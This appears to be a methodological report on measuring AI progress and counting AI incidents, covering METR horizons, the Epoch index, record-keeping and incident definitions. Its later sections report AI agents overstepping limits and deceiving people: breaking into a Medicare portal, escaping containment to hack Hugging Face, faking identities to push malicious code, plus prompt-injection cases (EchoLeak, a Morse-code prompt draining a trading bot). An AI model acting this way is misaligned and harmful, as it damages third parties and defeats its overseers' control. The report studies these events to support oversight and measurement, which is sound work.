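METR may well have to recompute the series again. The March note reports other reasonable ways of fitting the curve to Claude Opus 4.6's results, across which the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. One check counted all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This could only improve its record, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten to allow for a few failures on easy tasks. Giving every model's curve the same steepness produced the best predictions of results left out of the fit. If METR adopts that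 method, recent horizons will probably change more than old ones, as they did in March.

The choice of tasks can also affect models unevenly. Using only METR's private tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the note suggests that a few optimisation tasks, which suit this model, may explain the drop.

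### Linking many tests at once

Linking tests in pairs becomes impractical with dozens of benchmarks, because few models have taken any particular pair. The Epoch Capabilities Index links them all at once by fitting the formula σ(α × (C − D)) to the whole table of scores, where σ is the logistic function, C is a model's capability, and D and α are a benchmark's difficulty and slope. In an invented example with α = 1 for both benchmarks, model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model Z scores 50% on a new one, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. Model M scores 80% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one, which places it 1.39 units above the old benchmark and 1.39 units below the new one. The new benchmark is therefore 2.77 units harder, and Z is 2.77 units more capable than A, even though A and Z never took the same test.

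If the new benchmark's α were 2 instead of 1, the gap would be only 2.08 units. One shared model isn't enough to determine α, so the method needs several shared models of different ability. Ho and colleagues fitted their original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

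The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero point and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale. It scores 150 in the published index, where it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the two fixed points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that these two models' scores therefore have no uncertainty, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

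Epoch AI warns that it may revisit these calibration points. New benchmarks can also change the scores of old models, because the method estimates everything together. An index value therefore depends on its edition as much as a METR horizon does.

A more stable approach is to keep the existing estimates for each benchmark fixed. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes field-specific indices that take each benchmark's difficulty and α from the general index and estimate only the models' capabilities. In a long series, fixing these values would stop new benchmarks from changing earlier scores, but it would also preserve any early errors in the values.

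Using the single number, the fitted formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But on GeoBench, which tests more than text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the predictions were too low for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, so adding coding benchmarks to the index would tend to favour Claude models even if no model had changed.

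Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored high enough on them to determine the curve. Because they use one average score per benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

Analysing every question separately would avoid the splitting problem. This is the usual approach in item response theory, the branch of educational testing that inspired the index. It needs question-level results, which many benchmarks don't provide. Another problem is that the standard tools were made for human exams, as Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve.

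Jiang and colleagues simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using question characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They generated the answers with three common item response models and compared four estimation methods. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The methods that still worked could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions when there were few AI models or their abilities were far from a bell curve.

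These simulations concern individual questions, so they don't directly test Epoch AI's method. But Epoch AI also has to estimate each benchmark's α from too few models, many of which come from a handful of companies. Splitting the benchmarks into thousands of questions would not necessarily make the index more reliable.

### The dispute over units

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The main objection is that benchmark scores can't establish this, because the equal steps come from the choice of formula. If X stands for e<sup>C</sup> and Y for e<sup>D</sup>, then:

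σ(α × (C − D)) = X<sup>α</sup> / (X<sup>α</sup> + Y<sup>α</sup>)

C and X predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could show which is the true measure of ability. But if capability rises linearly on C, it grows exponentially on X.

The two best-known charts of AI progress, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index, use different scales. Both come from logistic curves, but where Epoch AI's formula uses a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, METR's uses the logarithm of the model's time horizon and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. METR reports the horizon itself, which grows exponentially, while Epoch AI reports capability, which grows roughly in a straight line. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, an index that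 gains 15 points a year and a horizon that doubles every four months represent the same progress. It would therefore be a mistake to cite one chart as evidence that AI is improving steadily and the other as evidence that its progress is exploding.

Many claims hold on either scale because they don't need a unit. The order of the models is the same on both, and so is a forecast of when some model will reach 50% on a particular benchmark. An abrupt change of pace also appears on both, because if C suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, so does X at that moment. Gradual acceleration depends on the scale, since a straight line on one is a curve on the other, so anyone who claims it has to defend the choice of scale.

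Another response is to use a unit that doesn't depend on the models being tested. METR does this by measuring difficulty in human working time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the related criticism that abilities estimated with item response theory depend on which test-takers are in the sample, and proposes scales that don't. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) takes the unusual approach of measuring intelligence in bits, the unit of information. Units like these keep the scale from shifting when new models arrive. However, Nguyen and Fithian's finding about the uneven difficulty of METR's tasks shows that equal steps on such a scale aren't necessarily equal gains in ability.

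Defenders of these scales can also cite their agreement with each other. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Progress also appears to have sped up on both measures in 2024. In Ho and colleagues' data, growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April, while Kwa and colleagues saw signs that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to four.

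But the two measures could agree because they share a fault. Both join easier tests to harder ones. METR's suite contains 66 very short software tasks, and nearly all the rest come from a separate collection of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement will look faster once models have mastered the short tasks. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and reasoning models, which are especially good at such tests, began to appear later in 2024. Both measures could therefore show progress speeding up around the same year, even if AI in general had kept improving at its earlier pace.

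The index has some protection against this because each benchmark has its own α, but only if the S-shaped curve fits old and new benchmarks equally well. METR's formula has less protection. Its β varies by model, not by task, so it can't account for some groups of tasks having steeper curves than others. METR lists task-specific steepness among the reasonable changes it has not yet tried.

Another reason for caution about the agreement is that when Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for further study. The later analysis by Epoch AI, which judged curves by how well they predicted new models, is better evidence that something changed. But the measures could still share faults, because those that showed a speed-up again relied heavily on mathematics and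 programming. Refitting METR's trend using only the longer tasks would be a more direct check. If the bend in 2024 remained, the join between short and long tasks could not have caused it.

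## Recording results and events when they happen

Contemporaneous recording means writing down a result or event when it happens, with the date, and keeping that first record even after a later version replaces it. METR could correct its time horizons in March 2026 because it still had the results of the individual test runs. It could not have recalculated the horizons from the published chart alone.

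Recording results and events when they happen protects a series against faulty memory, hindsight and unannounced changes to published figures. A tester asked in 2026 how many attempts a model was given in 2024 may have to guess. After an AI agent deletes a company's files, an odd log entry from a month earlier starts to look like a warning.

The records that survive can be unrepresentative too. Suppose a team tests a model on ten benchmarks in 2025 and gets an average of 50%, but puts only the best five results, which average 60%, into a presentation. A year later the presentation is all that anyone can find. If the next model averages 65% on all ten benchmarks, the gain will look like 5 points instead of 15.

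The guideline on good clinical practice from ICH, an international body that sets common standards for drug trials, requires source records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. A source record, such as a hospital chart, holds the first report of an observation. "Attributable" means that a reader can tell which person or system produced the record. Researchers may correct a source record, but the correction must be traceable and leave the original entry visible.

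The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) calls for each piece of data to carry both the time it was observed and the time it was stored. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 9:00 and enters it at 17:00, the record shows the eight-hour gap. The guideline doesn't bind people who test AI models or collect incident reports, but they could record both times with little effort, and doing so would prevent several of the problems below.

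### Release, test and publication dates

A benchmark score has at least three dates: when the developer released the model, when someone tested it and when the tester published the result. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation and warns that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be significant.

Plotting results by publication date instead of model release date can change a trend a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, which came out roughly two months earlier. METR added GPT-5.2 to its page on 4 February 2026 and Opus 4.6 on 20 February, so by publication date the horizon would seem to have doubled in 16 days.

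A constant delay does no harm to the slope, because it moves the whole line to the right. The slope changes when the delay grows or shrinks. In this invented series, the tester gets one month faster with each model:

| Model | Time horizon | Released | Delay | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | month 0 | 3 months | month 3 |
| B | 2 hours | month 4 | 2 months | month 6 |
| C | 4 hours | month 8 | 1 month | month 9 |
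| D | 8 hours | month 12 | none | month 12 |

By release date, horizons double every four months. By publication date, they double every three, and the difference comes entirely from the tester's efficiency.

Release dates suit most claims about AI progress, since they show when customers could first use a model. Publication dates are better for judging old forecasts. A forecaster writing in January 2026 couldn't have used a score that came out in February, or a correction that came out in March, so a fair test of the forecast uses the figures as they stood in January.

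The test date matters mainly because companies can change a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it overly flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses this episode to show how hard it can be to trace a failure to its cause. Someone who finds a score labelled "GPT-4o, spring 2025" needs to know whether the test took place before or after the update. The test date also matters for agents that can search the web, because someone may have posted the answers between one test and the next.

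### Filling in scores for old models

A new benchmark has no past results, so its builders often run older models on it. This is legitimate if they can still get exactly the same model, test it under the same conditions as the rest of the series, and record the test date next to the release date. Open-weight models are the easiest to rerun. The builders should also decide which old models to include before seeing any scores, because otherwise they may stop adding models when the curve looks right.

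The most tempting mistake is to retest only some of the old models. Suppose that a newer harness raises scores, and that three models would do as follows (the figures are invented):

| Model | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 32% |
| 2025 | 35% | 45% |
| 2026 | not tested | 50% |

In the new harness, progress slows from 13 points to 5. But the tester might rerun the 2024 model and keep the old score for 2025, perhaps because rerunning the 2025 model is expensive. The chart would then show 32%, 35% and 50%, and progress would appear to speed up from 3 points to 15.

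Even a complete set of new scores for older models doesn't necessarily show what people could do with those models in the past. If a 2024 model solves a task in 2026 with the help of better software, its trained weights were good enough for that task all along. But the result doesn't show that anyone could have solved the task with the model in 2024, when the software didn't exist.

After a developer withdraws a model, researchers can still use a capability index to predict its missing score, but the prediction adds no new evidence about the trend and should be marked as an estimate on any plot. If the developer has changed the model but still sells it under the old name, a new score measures the changed version and is weak evidence about the original.

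### Logs, snapshots and change histories

Logs are the most basic record of events as they happen. Software writes timestamped entries automatically while a test or an agent is running. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep an agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and share them with investigators on request. Public incident databases rarely contain details such as an agent's written reasoning, because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive.

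Without these records, people may mistake the cause of a failure. In one of Ezell and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a customer support agent sometimes gives generic advice because a limit on requests has stopped it from looking up the customer's orders. Someone who read only the conversation would probably conclude that the model was incompetent. If many companies removed such limits the following year, the same person might think that models had improved.

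A snapshot is a frozen, dated copy of a dataset, like the one behind Costa's audit. It lets other people repeat an analysis on the same data and find out what has changed since. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises researchers who count incidents by company to record the date of their copy, because editors sometimes merge duplicate entries. For example, suppose the database, a public archive of reported harms involving AI, lists 30 incidents under a company's full name and 12 under its abbreviation, with two appearing under both. Once editors combine the two names, the company's total rises by a third, from 30 to 40, even though no new incidents have occurred.

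A change history records the old value, the new value and the reason for each alteration. METR's update log does this imperfectly. METR launched the page on 6 February 2026, but the log contains 11 earlier entries going back to March 2025, so METR must have added those after the fact, presumably from its previous announcements. The log also lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max twice, in November 2025 and February 2026, with no explanation. METR may have measured the model again on its new set of tasks.

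### Registering a plan before the test

Logs and snapshots preserve what happened, but they can't show which results the tester would have reported if the scores had come out differently. To show that, the tester has to write down a plan in advance and deposit it where nobody can edit it unnoticed. Clinical trials already work roughly this way. The European Medicines Agency expects a trial's protocol to specify what data researchers will collect, who will collect them, when, and with which tools.

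For an AI benchmark, a useful plan would specify the models, the tasks, the test protocol, the rule for handling cheating and the analysis, which is the easiest part to overlook. If someone tests for acceleration in five independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Choosing one method in advance keeps that chance at 5%, and the report can still include the other four as exploratory analyses.

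Registration needn't reveal secret test questions. The tester can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, and release the file later. Anyone can then recompute the code to confirm that the file hasn't changed. An organisation could still register 20 plans and reveal only the one that worked, so a registry should also show how many plans each organisation has filed.

Plans for testing new AI models can't specify every detail, because testers often don't know in advance which harness will suit a model. A plan could instead specify how testers will choose the harness, for example through trials on practice tasks, as METR does.

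### Which date an incident gets

An incident has four dates that researchers often confuse: the event, its discovery, its disclosure to the public and its entry in a database. Atherton and McGregor warn that such dates can lie months or years apart. They instruct the database's editors to date each incident by the first of these that the evidence supports:

1. the date of the harmful event;
2. the date when harm first occurred, for an ongoing episode;
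3. the earliest identifiable event, for a bounded series such as a fraud campaign;
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, with a note explaining the choice;
5. the date of the first public report of harm;
6. the publication date of the source on which the editor based the entry, as a last resort.

This order suits anyone studying when harm happens, but it affects trends in two ways. Suppose a lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges that a hiring program has discriminated against applicants since 2023. If the complaint documents the first unfair decision, the incident is counted in 2023, and that year's total rises three years later. If it doesn't, the incident may be counted in 2026. A growing share of entries with fallback dates would therefore shift incidents towards the present and create a false increase. If the editors have marked those entries, researchers can check for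 this by repeating the count without them.

The guide also makes it optional to note the gap between an incident and its entry. That may be reasonable for editors with limited time, but researchers need the entry date of every incident to estimate how late reports usually arrive. The European Medicines Agency's requirement to keep both times is the better model.

### From the Medicare breach to the announcement

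In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The case is unusually well documented because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The table combines the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* with dates from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The number of days is calculated from these dates.

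| Stage | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | 54 at most |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency reports the breach to the national cyber security centre | about 15 September | 88 |
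| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | about 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

The date of the breach depends on the time zone. Tom's Hardware puts it on 18 June and counts 84 days to the email. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The count therefore seems to start on an American date and end on an Australian one, and the real interval was just under 83 days. One day hardly matters here, but it could move an incident at the end of a month into a different month's total, so a database should record the time zone.

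OpenAI found the breach by looking back through billions of evaluation and training runs. This was possible because logs from June still existed in August, and the same logs allow the timeline to place the break-in within about an hour. The Australian government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, so without OpenAI's logs the incident might never have been counted.

The order in which companies disclose incidents may also distort recent data. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports that apparently didn't include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", while the six came from faster tracks. Data for the latest months will therefore tend to omit cases that affected people outside the company.

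A company may also disclose several incidents at once. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Counting by disclosure date would put all three break-ins in July, creating a false cluster.

### Correcting recent counts for late reports

Dating incidents by when they happened avoids such false clusters, but the most recent months always show too few incidents. A chart drawn on 1 September 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach in June.

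Suppose that 100 incidents happen every month. A database records 40% of them within one month, 55% within two, 70% within three and all of them within a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each month's incidents happen on the first day. A researcher who downloads the data on 1 January would find:

| Month of the incidents | Age | Recorded so far | Share usually recorded by that age | Corrected count |
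|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous January | 12 months | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| October | 3 months | 70 | 70% | 100 |
| November | 2 months | 55 | 55% | 100 |
| December | 1 month | 40 | 40% | 100 |

The recorded counts fall by 60% over the year, although the true number never changes. To correct them, the researcher divides each count by the share of incidents that the database has usually recorded by that age:

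estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far / usual share recorded by that age

The researcher can estimate the usual share of incidents recorded after each delay from older months, for which nearly all the reports have arrived. If the database publishes entry dates, the researcher can count how many of those months' incidents it had recorded after one month, two months and so on. If not, the researcher can get these counts from old snapshots of the database, which is a good reason to save one every month.

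The correction magnifies chance variation. If each of December's 100 incidents independently has a 40% chance of being in the database by 1 January, the corrected count will typically be about 12 too high or too low, compared with about 7 for October. The method is nearly useless for rare events. If three serious incidents happened in December, there is a 22% chance that the database contains none of them yet, and dividing zero by 40% would give a corrected count of zero.

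Changes in the delays are a more serious problem. If editors get faster and record 60 of December's incidents within a month, dividing by the old 40% gives 150, a false rise of 50%. If they fall behind and record 20, the result is 50. A new legal deadline, a wave of press interest or a company's search through its old logs could all change the delays. The researcher can spot a change early by checking how quickly the counts for recent months grow. With the usual delays, a month's count grows from 40 to 55 between its first and second snapshots. If it starts at 60 and grows only to 65, reports are probably arriving sooner, and the old shares no longer apply.

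A simpler option is to count, for each month, only the incidents that the database recorded within three months of the event. In the example, this gives 70 for every month, which correctly shows no trend. The researcher has to give up the latest two months and still has to assume that delays are stable, but doesn't need to estimate anything. Neither method can recover incidents that never reach the database.

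Collecting data sooner would leave less to correct. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter incident databases. They instead searched the social network X for screenshots and shared links of users' conversations with AI systems, looking for signs of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the developers or users want) and related behaviour. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 such transcripts.

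Shaffer Shane and colleagues think this kind of monitoring could pick up an incident within minutes. But a post's date shows when the user shared the conversation, which may be long after it took place. Users also delete posts. If researchers collect six months of posts only at the end, the oldest month will be missing the most posts, and incidents will seem to be increasing even if they aren't. Saving each post soon after it appears avoids that problem.

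## Deciding what counts as one incident

Anyone who counts incidents needs a case definition, which is the rule for what qualifies, and a unit, which is the rule for where one incident ends and the next begins. Careful researchers who choose different rules can get different trends from the same events.

What counts as one incident varies even within one database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. One incident covers the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users by Discord's automated moderation system, while two delivery robot crashes into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart, are listed separately. Both choices are sensible, but as a result the total is neither the number of people harmed nor the number of malfunctions.

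### The five-question test

The database's editors decide what to include by asking five questions, which Atherton and McGregor set out in their guide:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm? (Would the same harm probably have happened in much the same way without it?)
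4. Was there harm, or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Here, an event counts as near harm only if the AI system helped create a situation that could easily have caused harm and something independent of the system prevented it. For example, it is near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

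An event that passes the test becomes an incident with its own number. A report is a source document about an incident, such as a news article or a court filing, and one incident can have many reports. Counting incidents instead of reports keeps press interest from inflating the total. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database when it held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, so counting reports would have roughly quadrupled the total.

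If a danger has not yet led to a qualifying event, the editors file it as an issue. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. The database groups variants under the first incident, but editors can list a variant separately if grouping would hide important differences.

Grouping variants suits people who want examples of what can go wrong, but it makes the database much less useful for measuring how often things go wrong. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people when a chatbot has millions of users. If the chatbot makes the same harmful mistake a hundred times, the incident count may rise by only one.

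### Applying the test to Hugging Face and EchoLeak

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face passes all five questions. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a harder case. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, as Ezell and colleagues describe.

| Question | Hugging Face | EchoLeak |
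|---|---|---|
| Specific event? | Yes, an intrusion in July 2026 | Not unless someone attacked a real user |
| AI system? | Yes, OpenAI's models | Yes, Copilot |
| Causal role? | Yes, the agents carried out the intrusion | Yes, Copilot would have disclosed the data |
| Harm or near harm? | Yes, unauthorised access to company systems | Only potential harm |
| Evidence? | Yes, both companies published accounts | Yes, but only of the flaw |

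The AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that stay inside testing, but it includes the Hugging Face attack, which began as a test, because the agents reached another company's working systems. It lists the attack as one incident, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports. One report covers the compromise of a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. Another editor might have counted that compromise separately because the victim was different.

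Atherton and McGregor's rules classify EchoLeak as an issue, not an incident, if only researchers ever used it. It would become an incident if criminals exploited it, or if an attack on a real target failed because of outside circumstances. Ezell and colleagues call EchoLeak an incident in their case study. They want to learn why AI agents fail, and a flaw caught in time is useful for that, but anyone counting incidents should not mix the two definitions.

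### The OECD's definitions and its news monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" only for events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. This includes harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". Suppose a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. The AI Incident Database would count this as an incident because harm nearly occurred, while the OECD would probably call it a hazard.

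The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also draws the boundaries between events differently. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first groups articles into events. AI models then classify each event and each article as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the articles' labels differ from the event's, the event takes the most common label among the articles, so the wording of press coverage can change an incident into a hazard. Finally, another model checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

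The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event, which is a serious problem for big stories that stay in the news.

The Hugging Face attack appears in at least seven of the monitor's entries. The earliest is the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from 21 July. The latest, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), from 6 September, also covers the takeover of a programming site. A monthly chart based on entry dates would show five events in July, one in August and one in September. Some of the entries add new victims or other cases, but counting each entry as a separate incident would count the same attack seven times.

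The AI-written summaries can also contradict each other. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, but states that no agents left OpenAI's network.

The OECD's monitor is better suited to finding events than to counting them. Its methodology page gives two different rates, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still re-labelling older entries, so a time series that spans that date may mix two methods.

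### Events that companies must report by law

Legal definitions are narrower because they impose duties on companies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare several of them. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
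- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies don't have to report near misses, but they must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and any other serious incident within 15 days.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, instead defines four categories of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must normally report an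 incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. No event discussed here comes close to that threshold, so the earlier version would have been a very poor source of trend data.

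Not all of these duties apply in December 2026. SB 53 is in force, but the RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Its deadlines will probably have little effect until the EU's high-risk rules apply, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

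Since August 2025, the AI Act has separately required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps them comply. Its third draft asked signatories to report the chain of events and analyse the root cause, but Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis.

The next table shows how three events would probably be classified under four definitions. The last row covers the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, in which agents tried to deceive real people but caused no known harm. The two legal columns show only whether the event fits the definition, not whether the law covers the organisation involved.

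| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Incident | Incident | Only if the harm to property was serious | Only if it fits the deception category |
| EchoLeak | Issue | Hazard | No | No |
| AISI tests | Incident | Probably a hazard | No | No |

SB 53's deception category fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. The agents escaped OpenAI's restrictions, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour.

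Reports filed under these laws should eventually be better documented than news stories, but they will cover far fewer events. Researchers also can't combine the filings into one series without adjusting for when reporting began under each law. If New York begins receiving reports in 2027, the total will rise even if nothing about AI has changed.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two hacking challenges, each set in its own simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5.

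In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects.

The number of incidents depends on the unit:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action | 19 |
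| Run with at least one such action | 10 |
| Connected episode | 1 |
| Event with confirmed harm | 0 |

AISI does not count the 19 actions as 19 incidents, because they belonged to a few connected behaviours and came mostly from one agent's sustained activity. The figure also depends on how finely the reviewers divided that activity. The total might have been higher if they had counted each fake identity as a separate action, and would have been lower if they had counted the whole attempt on the software project as one.

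Counting the ten runs separately is better for judging how often this behaviour occurred in the test, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The messages may have made misbehaviour more likely in later runs, so a margin of error that assumes the runs were independent would be too narrow.

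The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists a single incident that mentions all 19 actions. This follows from Atherton and McGregor's rules. The usual exclusion for testing doesn't apply because the agents' activity left the test environment and reached real people. The attempted attack counts as near harm because the maintainer's refusal was an outside intervention. Under their guide, editors can also treat a bounded operation with shared tools and aims as one incident.

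Zero is the correct count of harmful events, but it would be a misleading measure of what the agents tried to do.

For a long-term series, the most defensible choice is to count the AISI case as one incident and record the ten runs and 19 actions alongside it, so that researchers can count past events again if the unit changes. The choice has to be consistent across cases. The AI Incident Database has at least two separate incidents for break-ins during Anthropic's own evaluations. Different victims and methods justify separate records, but comparing two or more incidents at Anthropic with one at AISI would reveal little about which organisation's tests went wrong more often.

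Another of the database's rules can cause double counting, because editors may record a campaign as one incident and also give some of its parts their own records. If a scam campaign has three victims and each gets a separate record, the database will hold four incidents for three harms. Anyone counting incidents should count either campaigns or their parts, not both.

Better safeguards can also lower the count even if the models don't change. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block unsanctioned actions during a test. If the same agent tried the same attack next year and the monitor blocked its first step, the failure would stay inside testing. The database count would probably fall from one to zero, although the agent would be just as likely to try the attack and just as able to carry it out without the monitor.

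### What an incident shows about capability

The AISI case is good evidence that by July 2026 an AI agent could research a project's maintainers, create false identities and keep up a deception when challenged. The attempt failed, so it doesn't show that the agent could get malicious code into a well-run project. AISI had disabled the developers' filters against dangerous hacking and given the agents internet access. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. The behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what the versions sold to the public would do.

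Many incidents reveal more about an agent's permissions than about its skill. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the machine became unusable. A much simpler program with the same access could have done that. If companies give next year's agents more access, such incidents may become more common even if the models don't improve.

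A person may also have done the difficult part. In one entry in Atherton's list, an X user reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. The user devised the trick, and someone had already given the bot the power to move the money. The incident shows the system was vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that Grok could plan a theft.

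Weak defences can make an attacker look more capable too. In one of the Anthropic incidents, an internal research model reportedly scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application. It used SQL injection, a well-known technique for sending unauthorised commands to a database, and credentials from an exposed debugging page. This is evidence that the model could find and exploit a poorly protected system without being told which one to attack, but not that it could break into a system with ordinary protection.

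### What the report needs to contain

Ezell and colleagues' framework is meant for finding the causes of incidents, but the information it asks for would also help to separate a model's ability from everything else that contributed. Adapted to capability claims, it suggests that a report should cover four things:

- **Model version.** The exact model and system version, with settings such as temperature, so that researchers can place the event on a timeline and try to reproduce it.
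- **Autonomy.** A log of the instructions, actions and tool outputs, to establish which steps the agent chose for itself.
- **Access.** The tools available, what they allowed the agent to do, and whether it received its credentials from a person or obtained them itself.
- **Human role.** Who set the task, who helped or intervened during it, and what defences the agent had to overcome.

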